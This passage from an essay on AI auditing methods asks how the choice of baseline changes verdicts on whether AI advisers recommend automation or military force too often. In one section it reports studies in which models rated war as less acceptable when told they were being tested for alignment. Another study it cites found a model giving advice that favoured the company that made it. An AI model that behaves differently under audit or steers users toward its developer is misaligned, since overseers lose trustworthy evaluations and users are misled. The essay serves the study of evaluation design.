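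A developer could close the 12-point gap by making the adviser recommend AI less often or the firm more often, and the matched comparison would show the same improvement either way. To judge which change is better, the auditor needs an outside baseline for at least one version, such as a panel's ratings or an expected-value calculation on a sample of cases. Suppose the baseline supports handing the work to the firm in 45% of cases. The adviser's 50% rate for the firm is then 5 points too high. If the label carries no real information, the right rate for AI is also 45%, and the adviser's 62% is 17 points too high.

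## The view that no baseline is neutral

Even a matched comparison needs an outside baseline to show which answer should change, and sceptics doubt that any such baseline can be neutral. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every baseline ranks some outcomes above others.
2. Ranking outcomes is a value judgement.
3. So an auditor who reports an excess is only repeating the value judgement in the baseline.

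If no baseline is neutral, an auditor who says that a chatbot recommends claims software 17 points too often is only expressing a preference for recommending it less often than the chatbot does.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether Bengaluru, Mumbai or Delhi is the best city to live in. No answer is clearly correct until the user says how much weight to give jobs, cost, safety, climate and lifestyle. Similarly, whether to automate a claims office depends on how the manager weighs savings against a policyholder's wish to deal with a person.

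### Present practice as a baseline

An auditor might try to avoid choosing weights by using what people already do as the baseline. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised a similar approach in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it struck down other labour laws, including minimum wages. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises Sunstein's article as arguing that the justices' main error was to treat the market under the common law as part of nature, although the law had created it. They therefore saw a minimum wage as interference and the absence of one as neutral.

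Bernstein disputes this history. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein agreed that his article "was not a work of legal history" but maintained that the Court had used common-law baselines to question legislation. Even if Bernstein is right about the justices, an auditor can still make the mistake of treating a baseline as neutral.

Suppose 80 of 100 claims offices already use software, and an adviser recommends it to 70. The adviser is 10 percentage points too cautious if the baseline is current practice. If the baseline is practice a decade ago, when only 10 offices used software, the same advice is 60 points too keen. The 80 offices may have automated because the software was better, because a vendor offered a discount or because an earlier chatbot told them to, and we can't tell which from the rate. An adviser that recommends nothing leaves the software in place in those offices, which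 favours AI over staff.

Present practice is just as doubtful a baseline when it is already a race. Suppose two companies each release a more powerful AI system every three months, and one asks an AI whether to keep up that pace. HCSS's definition of escalation requires a change in behaviour, so an auditor who uses it would count "carry on" as restraint. An auditor whose baseline is a world in which neither company was racing would find that the same advice keeps both in a dangerous contest.

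Doing nothing can favour one side even without a race. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly helps the stronger side, and that neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation. If the larger navy rammed the patrol boat, advice to ignore the ramming may leave that navy in control of the disputed waters.

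Richard Thaler and Sunstein point out in their 2008 book *Nudge* that someone who runs a cafeteria has to put some food first, and the order affects what people choose. An adviser likewise has to mention either the software or the staff first. The auditor can check that the order is random. Random ordering evens out the effect across many managers, but each manager still sees only one order.

### How far the argument goes

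The claim that every baseline ranks outcomes is true of an expected-value benchmark, because the payoffs are a ranking. It is less true of a cross-model consensus, because an auditor can report that a model recommends force 10 percentage points more often than the median without ranking outcomes. The auditor ranks them only by calling the difference a fault. Matched comparisons don't rank AI above human assessors or one country above another, but they assume that swapping these labels shouldn't change the advice. Someone who believes that policyholders are entitled to a human decision would reject that assumption, and so might a ministry advising on a dispute between an ally and a rival.

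A ranking is a value judgement, as sceptics say, but some value judgements are much less controversial than others. If software for processing claims costs more than staff, takes longer and makes more errors of every kind, an auditor who faults advice to buy it relies on values that nearly every manager shares. It would be similarly uncontroversial to fault a reply to the ramming that would lead to more deaths, give up more of the sea and make war more likely than another available reply. Most real choices involve trade-offs, so this argument answers sceptics only in the easy cases.

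The conclusion goes too far, because a verdict also depends on how often the adviser actually recommends software. An auditor who has settled on a baseline of 45% still has to find out whether the adviser does so 30% or 80% of the time. If it is 80%, an auditor who prefers a baseline of 60% will also find an excess. The argument does establish that a verdict is conditional on the values behind the baseline being the right ones.

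Some faults can be detected without a baseline rate. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow tests from economists who use surveys to value things that aren't sold, such as clean rivers. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various levels of annual tax. Whatever clean water is worth, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised voting yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5's support fell to zero at that price.

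An auditor could raise the software's error rate step by step, or the risk that sending a destroyer starts a war, and check that the adviser recommends using the software or sending the destroyer less often. But such tests can't show how often the adviser should recommend either action. The two newest models passed all the tests of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score, yet at that income they valued the improvements at roughly four and six times what people in the original survey did. The researchers conclude that these tests can show that a model's answers are coherent without showing that they are correct.

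### Neutrality by degrees

Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, an adviser may be able to get closer to it. Fisher and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, disclosing a bias, and letting people choose among many systems with different biases.

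Two of the eight kinds of neutrality conflict. "Uniform neutrality" means treating every user alike, as a chatbot does if it urges every manager to automate. "Reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own bias, so the chatbot would back whatever the manager already thinks, as Ministral mostly did on policy questions. Pradhan and colleagues decline to say which extreme is better. In their view, uniform neutrality leaves control with the developer, while reflective neutrality can make users more confident without testing their opinions. An auditor therefore has to report whether an adviser has become more uniform or more reflective, not just "more neutral".

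Fisher and colleagues' experiment also depended on value judgements. They chose the kind of response they wanted to each type of question, and they call those choices subjective. For questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, so by their standard it was too even-handed. Many people would agree with that judgement, but a government that rejects some of those rights would not.

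### The principal's own informed choice

Another reply is to let the principal supply the values, so that the baseline is what principals would choose if they were well informed and the adviser weren't pushing them either way. Sceptics can rightly object that respecting people's choices is itself a value judgement, but anyone who complains that auditors impose their values on a claims manager seems to accept that judgement already.

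Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* that, on questions about what someone ought to do, the main danger is that a model steers people toward a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. An adviser can avoid this without staying silent. Draft guidance in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* describes the AI as an adviser and "not a decision-maker", but tells it to give a recommendation when the user asks for one and has provided enough context.

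To measure such a baseline, an auditor can randomly assign principals to decide with or without the adviser. The rates r and b are then shares of decisions, not recommendations. Suppose 40% of claims offices automate without advice and 52% do so after talking to the chatbot, an excess of 12 points. Some of the excess may come from useful learning, so a third group should receive the relevant facts without a recommendation. If 49% of that group automate, the facts account for 9 of the 12 points, and the chatbot's other influence accounts for the remaining 3.

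Those facts should come from somewhere other than the adviser. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, on behalf of a user thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. A manager who got all the facts from such a model might be steered without realizing it.

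The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues included a no-advice group, which showed how much people gave on their own. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average they gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. An auditor who compared that answer with the £30.40 would have expected the model to make people far more generous. In the conversations, however, the model accommodated the user's perspective, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90.

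The lack of a significant difference between the groups is only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less than the no-advice group to about £1 more. An auditor would need about 1,600 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in automation as small as from 50% to 55%. No government will let an auditor decide at random whether it gets advice in a real crisis, so a test of escalation would have to use officials in a wargame.

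In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do if it could do the whole thing. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in only 15% of all answers. Many said in their own words that they wanted AI to do much of the work while they approved the important decisions.

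Such preferences can differ from what experts advise. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 844 work tasks, which found that workers wanted more human control than experts thought necessary on nearly half of the tasks. An adviser that followed the experts would not seem to recommend too much delegation when judged against an expert panel, but it would by the workers' own standard.

Milli and colleagues propose including other people's views in the AI's answer. In their method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the model picks a suitable population, questions AI simulations of people from it and summarises their opinions. It also tells the user whose views it consulted and how representative the summary is. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues prove in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* that a small number of simulations can approximately represent a much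 larger population.

A claims manager could use these simulations to see how policyholders and assessors feel about software before deciding. The choice of population still matters, since a ministry would probably hear different views from simulated naval officers than from simulated fishermen. But the ministry can see that choice and may be able to change it, which is rarely true of the values hidden in an ordinary recommendation. The simulations may also reflect the models' leanings, so auditors would need to compare them with real people's views.

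### When the principal's choice is a poor guide

Principals may not know enough for their choices to serve as a baseline. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that people need to learn the right answers afterwards to judge how reliable an AI assistant is. A claims manager can get this feedback by having experienced assessors recheck a sample of claims, but nobody can tell a minister what would have happened if the destroyer had stayed in port. The principal's informed choice is therefore a more practical baseline for delegation than for escalation.

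Earlier AI advice may also have shaped what principals want. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether any human baseline remains that AI hasn't influenced. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, though this may only mean that people who like automation try it sooner. Suppose the share of offices that automate without advice rises from 40% to 48% because managers have got used to software that chatbots once recommended. If 52% still automate after advice, the excess over the baseline falls from 12 points to 4, even though the adviser hasn't changed.

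Even an adviser that makes no recommendations could change what people want, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities toward personal concerns. Auditors can ask principals what they want before they use an adviser, then ask again some time after a conversation to see whether any change lasts. They can also look for signs of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* rates how far users hand over their moral judgements, and gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether they were selfish in a dispute over a sister's wedding. A choice made after such a conversation is weak evidence of what the person would have wanted without it.

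A well-informed choice can harm other people. An insurer may want software because it underpays claims, and a government may want to retaliate by ramming the other side's boat. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, how much people said a task affected those they cared about did not independently predict how much of it they wanted AI to do. An adviser that helped each principal do what it wanted would have an excess of zero in all these cases.

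The auditor therefore needs some limits that the principal doesn't set, such as insurance law or the rules on the use of force at sea. These limits are value judgements too, but legislatures and treaty signatories made them openly, and they bind the insurer and the government regardless of what either prefers. An auditor can report how far the advice moved principals from their informed choices and, separately, how often it recommended something outside those limits.

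## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Laws and treaties rule out some advice, but they leave most questions about claims software or a rammed patrol boat open. For those questions the auditor still needs a baseline, and any error in it passes into the result at full size. Let b* be the ideal baseline, meaning the rate at which the adviser should recommend AI (or force), given the right values and the best available evidence. Then:

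r − b = (r − b*) + (b* − b)

measured excess = true excess + baseline gap

Suppose an adviser recommends software in 62% of cases, the ideal rate is 60%, and the auditor compares the adviser with a panel that would recommend it in 50%. The measured excess is 12 percentage points, but only 2 come from the adviser, and the other 10 arise because the panel's rate is below the ideal. A panel can also hide a fault if it shares the adviser's bias.

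Nobody can observe b*, and people with different values may each have their own. But a fixed baseline differs from b* by the same amount for every adviser that answers the same cases, so the auditor can still rank advisers by their rates. This doesn't hold for matched comparisons, where each adviser supplies its own baseline.

An auditor who can't remove the gap may be able to work out how large it could be. Suppose the baseline could be wrong by up to g points in either direction and the tolerance is T. A measured excess then establishes a fault only if it is larger than T + g, and a pass only if it is no larger than T − g. With a tolerance of 5 and a possible gap of 10, the excess must be larger than 15 points to establish a fault, and no result can establish a pass, so the panel's 12 points would establish neither.

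### One adviser and six baselines

In an invented audit, an adviser answers 100 cases in which an office can give a task to AI, keep it with staff or hire an outside firm. It recommends AI in 62 of them. The auditor accepts a departure of up to 5 percentage points from the baseline.

| Baseline | b | Excess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 50 | +12 | Recommends AI too often |
| Accuracy alone | 70 | −8 | Recommends AI too rarely |
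| Accuracy, with a cost for lost oversight | 55 | +7 | Recommends AI too often |
| Even spread over the three options | 33 | +29 | Recommends AI too often |
| Other models | 64 | −2 | Pass |
| Same cases, AI relabelled as a human | 57 | +5 | Pass |

The relabelled cases give a pass only because the auditor accepts a difference of up to 5 points, and one more recommendation of AI would change that pass to a fault. If the tolerance were 10 points, only the panel and the even spread would show a fault, while a tolerance of 3 would leave the comparison with other models as the only pass.

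If the 100 cases are a sample of the questions that offices ask, the result is also subject to sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for 62 out of 100 runs from about 52% to 71%, which includes four of the six baselines. About 2,300 cases would narrow the interval to 2 points either way, but the six verdicts would probably still conflict.

### What the baselines disagree about

The two accuracy baselines differ by 15 cases. In those cases AI makes fewer errors, but the auditor who sets b at 55 thinks the loss of human oversight outweighs the reduction in errors. A manager and a policyholder could easily disagree about that, and more data on error rates wouldn't settle the disagreement. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask of AI delegation in general, "relative to what baseline, for whom". They point out that AI can offer support where human professionals are unavailable or unaffordable.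 A small office that could never hire a consultant may therefore care little that consultants would have recommended AI in only 50 cases.

The figure of 70 also depends on how reliable the performance data is. If a fairer test than the vendors' own moved 10 of the 70 cases back to staff, b would be 60 and the adviser would pass. Much of the data on escalation comes from wargames, which League and Dawson warn give players a strong bias toward action that real crises don't. If an auditor takes b from human players in a wargame and r from advice on realistic cases, the baseline will probably be too high and the adviser will look more restrained than it is.

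The panel and the other models differ by 14 cases. The experts may share an aversion to algorithms, the models may share errors that favour AI, or both, and we can't tell which from the two rates. An auditor could find out by having some offices try a task both with AI and without it, which is feasible for water damage but not for naval crises.

All six calculations also let opposite mistakes cancel, even if wrongly recommending AI costs an office far more than wrongly rejecting it.

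### The same models, opposite biases

Bo and colleagues got very different results from two reasonable tests of the same models. Besides the bets on past predictions, they asked the eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, with the gap ranging from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for the larger Llama 3 model.

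These models look biased against algorithms if the baseline is equal trust. The bias is smaller if the baseline is public opinion, because people in the earlier human study also trusted the human more, in 77% of tasks. Neither comparison shows that the models made a mistake, since they had no information about how well either party performed, and a pilot may well deserve more trust than an unspecified algorithm.

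In their bets, by contrast, the models favored the algorithm. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly better at backing the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human, and the reverse was true in only 3. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference. Here the records set b at 50%, so an auditor can call any excess above that an error.

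In January 2026 they repeated both tests with six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Their regression coefficients for the two rounds of betting imply roughly these rates for a typical task:

| Models | Back the better predictor when it is human | Back it when it is the algorithm | Choose the algorithm overall | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% | 73% | +23 |
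| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% | 64% | +14 |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% | 52.5% | +2.5 |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% | 51.5% | +1.5 |

At a tolerance of 5 points, the old models fail and the new ones pass. The remaining effect of the label could also be due to chance (p = 0.06).

For five of the six newer models, the average difference between trust in humans and trust in algorithms was indistinguishable from zero, and GPT-5 rated algorithms slightly higher. But when Bo and colleagues counted which of the two got the higher rating, all six models favored the algorithm more often than chance would explain, reversing the lean toward humans in 2024. An auditor who averages the ratings would therefore pass five models, while one who counts which got the higher rating would fault all six.

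The more relevant test depends on what the principal asks. A claims manager who supplies error rates is asking something like the betting question. One who only asks whether to trust AI with water damage claims is asking something closer to what the trust ratings measure, and that may be the more common question.

### When the test changes the answer

Even a perfect baseline leads to the wrong verdict if the adviser behaves differently during the audit. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, each in the role of a country's leader, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, casualties and economic cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29.

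Suppose an auditor had set b at 15 on that scale. Without the sentence the models would be nearly 6 points too willing, and with it nearly 8 points too reluctant. The equation therefore needs a third term:

measured excess = true excess + baseline gap + (rate under audit − rate in use)

Using a cross-model consensus as the baseline removes only part of the effect of mentioning a test in the prompt. All 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned a test, but by 5 to 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from about 6 points above the average of the other 19 to about 8 below it. The chance of success had the largest effect on scores for 17 models when the prompt didn't mention a test, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it did. An auditor who changes one feature of a case, as in a matched comparison, could therefore measure a different effect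 depending on whether the prompt mentions a test.

Chupilkin's sentence is unusually blunt, and a model may react less to subtler signs of a test. He advises running audits both with and without an obvious sign and reporting both results. Repeated runs and random option order, which Scale AI also recommends, make r more trustworthy, but b still has to come from another source.

### Picking the baseline afterwards

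Anyone who has seen the table of six verdicts can pick the one that suits them and still quote a correct figure. The developer can report that its adviser recommends AI slightly less often than competing advisers do. An assessors' union can report that the adviser recommends AI 12 points too often, and a software vendor can complain that it does so 8 points too rarely.

The more baselines there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that an adviser passes against. If an adviser had a 30% chance of passing against each of six baselines, and the results were independent, it would have an 88% chance of passing against at least one (1 − 0.7⁶). Real baselines overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 30%.

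Even an honest auditor can favor the baseline that gives the expected verdict. An auditor who expected a pass and finds an excess of 12 points against the panel will probably look for flaws in the panel, and will find some. The same auditor may see −2 points against other models and stop looking, although that baseline has flaws too.

A developer has more opportunity than anyone else to get the verdict it wants. It can try many baselines in private and publish one, or train the adviser until it matches the baseline it plans to publish, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warn that they "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A developer that sells AI services also gains when its adviser recommends more of them.

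Even baselines built on similar definitions can give very different verdicts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five popular tests of whether AI models give harmful answers, all based on major providers' usage policies. They ran 13 models on each test's prompts and scored every answer by all five methods. For one test's prompts, the same set of answers was rated 97% unsafe by that test's own method, 45%, 35% and 29% by three others, and 12% by the fifth.

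The models at the extremes kept their places. Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scoring that could separate the models, while one finance model in the middle moved across nine positions. The invented audit shows the same pattern. An adviser that recommended AI in more than 75 cases would exceed every fixed baseline in the table by more than 5 points. One that recommended it in fewer than 45 would fall short of all of them except the even spread. For advisers in between, the verdict depends on the choice of baseline, so their developers have the most reason to care about it.

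### Planting a lean on purpose

An auditor can check a baseline without knowing the right answers by testing it on an adviser with a known fault. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, did this for safety scores in Norwegian, where no suitable benchmark existed. They tested whether their scoring could distinguish ordinary models from altered copies that no longer refused harmful requests. With reliable models asking the questions and grading the answers, a random run of the ordinary model scored as safer than a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time, and for some models every time.

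The check also showed that some graders were weak. Of the failures GPT-5 rated as serious, the smallest grading model rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Single runs were also unreliable. For ordinary models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points out of 100, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

For delegation advice, the auditor can tell one copy of the adviser to favour AI in close cases and another to favour people. Suppose their rates are 77 and 47, and the baselines stay as they were:

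| Baseline | Ordinary adviser (62) | Told to favour AI (77) | Told to favour people (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 50 | +12 | +27 | −3 |
| Accuracy alone, 70 | −8 | +7 | −23 |
| Accuracy with oversight, 55 | +7 | +22 | −8 |
| Even spread, 33 | +29 | +44 | +14 |
| Other models, 64 | −2 | +13 | −17 |
| AI relabelled as a human, 57 | +5 | +20 | −10 |

With the panel as the baseline, the copy told to favour people passes and the ordinary adviser fails. This could mean that the panel is also biased towards people, or that the ordinary adviser really does recommend AI too often. The even spread is a worse baseline because it makes even the copy told to favour people seem to recommend AI too often.

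A matched comparison would miss an instruction to favour handing work to anyone outside the office, and a consensus would miss a lean planted in every model. No baseline in the table would catch an adviser told to make no recommendation but to describe AI's advantages first and most warmly. Only a grader that checks for balanced presentation might catch it.

This test can't show where the baseline should be, because it would be just as sensitive to a planted change of 15 points if the panel moved from 50 to 30. Gautam and colleagues likewise claim only that their scores respond to the models' behaviour, and they leave it to domain experts to show that the scores reflect safety in real use. A planted lean is also cruder than one that comes from training, so the auditor should plant small leans as well as large ones to find the smallest fault the audit would detect.

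### Committing early and reporting several

Evaluators can guard against picking a baseline afterwards by publishing it before they run the adviser, along with the cases, the tolerance and how they will treat answers that state no preference. Gautam and colleagues call their version a claim contract. It fixes the scenarios, the scoring rules, the models used for questioning and grading, the settings and the number of runs. If any of these changes, the result counts as a new measurement and can't be compared with the old one.

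An early commitment can still be a bad one. The developer may already know how its adviser performs, so someone else should choose the cases, or at least hold some back. Unexpected problems can also arise after the plan is set. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a text analysis in which one language model failed completely in 36 cases, even though the researchers had registered their decisions beforehand. It also notes that new models appear faster than anyone can validate them, which makes it hard to justify a choice of model in advance. An auditor should be free to depart from the plan, provided the report gives the reason and the result the original plan would have produced.

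Choosing one baseline at the start leaves the other defensible baselines untested. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) ran 3,072 versions of one published study's analysis. Only six matched the original on all four outcomes. In about a third of the versions, at least one result pointed in the opposite direction.

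Combining five baselines, two ways to treat answers with no preference and two versions of the prompt would give 20 results for the invented audit. The auditor should look for the choice that changes the verdict rather than count how many results indicate a fault, because anyone could shift that count by including three similar panels. Here, a manager could act on a report stating that the adviser recommends AI more often than the panel does but less often than accuracy alone would support, and that the accuracy-based verdict depends on how much human oversight is worth in 15 cases.

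Someone still has to decide which baselines are defensible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) acknowledges that what counts as a "reasonable" analysis depends on the standards chosen, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. The even spread is a good candidate for removal, because its value depends on how someone divided the options. For the rest, the developer, the assessors and a policyholders' group could each nominate one baseline before the test. None of them would control the set, and the auditor would have only a few results to explain.

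### Different limits for different mistakes

Hospitals have long set separate limits for calling the full trauma team too rarely and too often. Undertriage means failing to call the team for an injured patient who needs it, and overtriage means calling it for one who doesn't. According to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, US guidance aims for less than 5% undertriage but accepts overtriage as high as 25% to 35%, since a missed patient may die and a needless call mostly wastes time.

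*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set three limits on the system's error rates before the analysis: under 5% for urgent cases treated as less serious than they were, under 15% for the same mistake in non-urgent cases, and under 30% for excessive caution. The researchers found no agreed standard for such systems, so they based the limits on related guidance and published error rates, and gave reasons for each.

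Unequal limits on two kinds of mistake imply a rate of exchange between them, which is worth calculating. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* estimated the effects of changing the rules for calling the trauma team at a Swiss trauma centre. Dropping the rule that called the team for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident would avoid 257 needless calls and miss 8 more patients, or about 32 calls avoided for each additional patient missed. Relaxing a rule about consciousness would avoid 28 calls and miss 9 more patients, or about 3 for each. A hospital that considers missing a patient as bad as 10 needless calls should make the first change and reject the second.

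Choosing the denominator takes as much care as choosing the limit. In Sweden, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* counted 50 severely injured patients who didn't get the full trauma team. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients for whom the full team wasn't called, which meets the 5% limit, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients, more than ten times the limit. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* explains that the American definition uses the first denominator and the Swedish guidelines use the second. The definition of need matters too. In German trauma centres, *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* found that judging need by the criteria for calling the team, instead of by an injury score, roughly tripled the number of patients counted as needing a team.

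An auditor of delegation advice can run into the same problem. Under the baseline that includes oversight, AI is the better choice in 55 of the 100 cases. Suppose the adviser recommends AI in 62 cases, made up of 50 of those 55 and 12 of the other 45. The 12 mistakes are 19% of its recommendations of AI and 27% of the cases that should have stayed with people. If the limit is 20%, the adviser passes when judged by the first rate but fails when judged by the second. The second rate is usually the better measure of how the adviser treats cases that need a person, because recommending AI more often where it is plainly the right choice doesn't lower that rate.

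Auditors should also avoid counting the same harm twice. An expected-value benchmark already includes the harm from each kind of mistake, so setting a tighter limit on one kind needs a further reason, such as the difficulty of rehiring assessors if the estimates prove wrong. For escalation, people will dispute which kind of mistake should have the tighter limit. A ministry that fears an accidental war will accept very little needless force, while one that agrees with Admiral Richard about deterrence will also worry about needless restraint. If auditors publish both limits, outsiders can at least see which mistake they took more seriously.

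### Putting the whole argument on record

Riedl and Matlin (2026) argue in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They think ordinary benchmarks can't establish this for open-ended wargames, where a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. One failure they name is escalation through adjudication, in which the rulings on each move can escalate the conflict. They would still use such games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions, since a game can expose a failure even if it can't prove that a system is safe.

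A ministry could object that a crisis leaves no time for the paperwork, but this objection is weak if the ministry prepares the case before it adopts the system. A stronger objection is that the ministry doesn't ask the same of its human advisers. However, a human adviser usually serves one ministry, while copies of one model may advise several governments at once.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. Pairs of human reviewers had been inconsistent in 3.0% of evaluations, and pairs of one human and one AI in 2.8%. The safety case uses the human rate as its baseline, with a tolerance of 5% fixed in advance. Because both numbers are stated, a critic can see that if the 5% applies to the difference between the two rates, as the formula suggests, the system would still pass if inconsistency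 rose from 3% to 8%. Consistency is also a limited standard, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong bid. And while a contracts office can calculate its baseline from past evaluations, a defence ministry has very few past crises to count.
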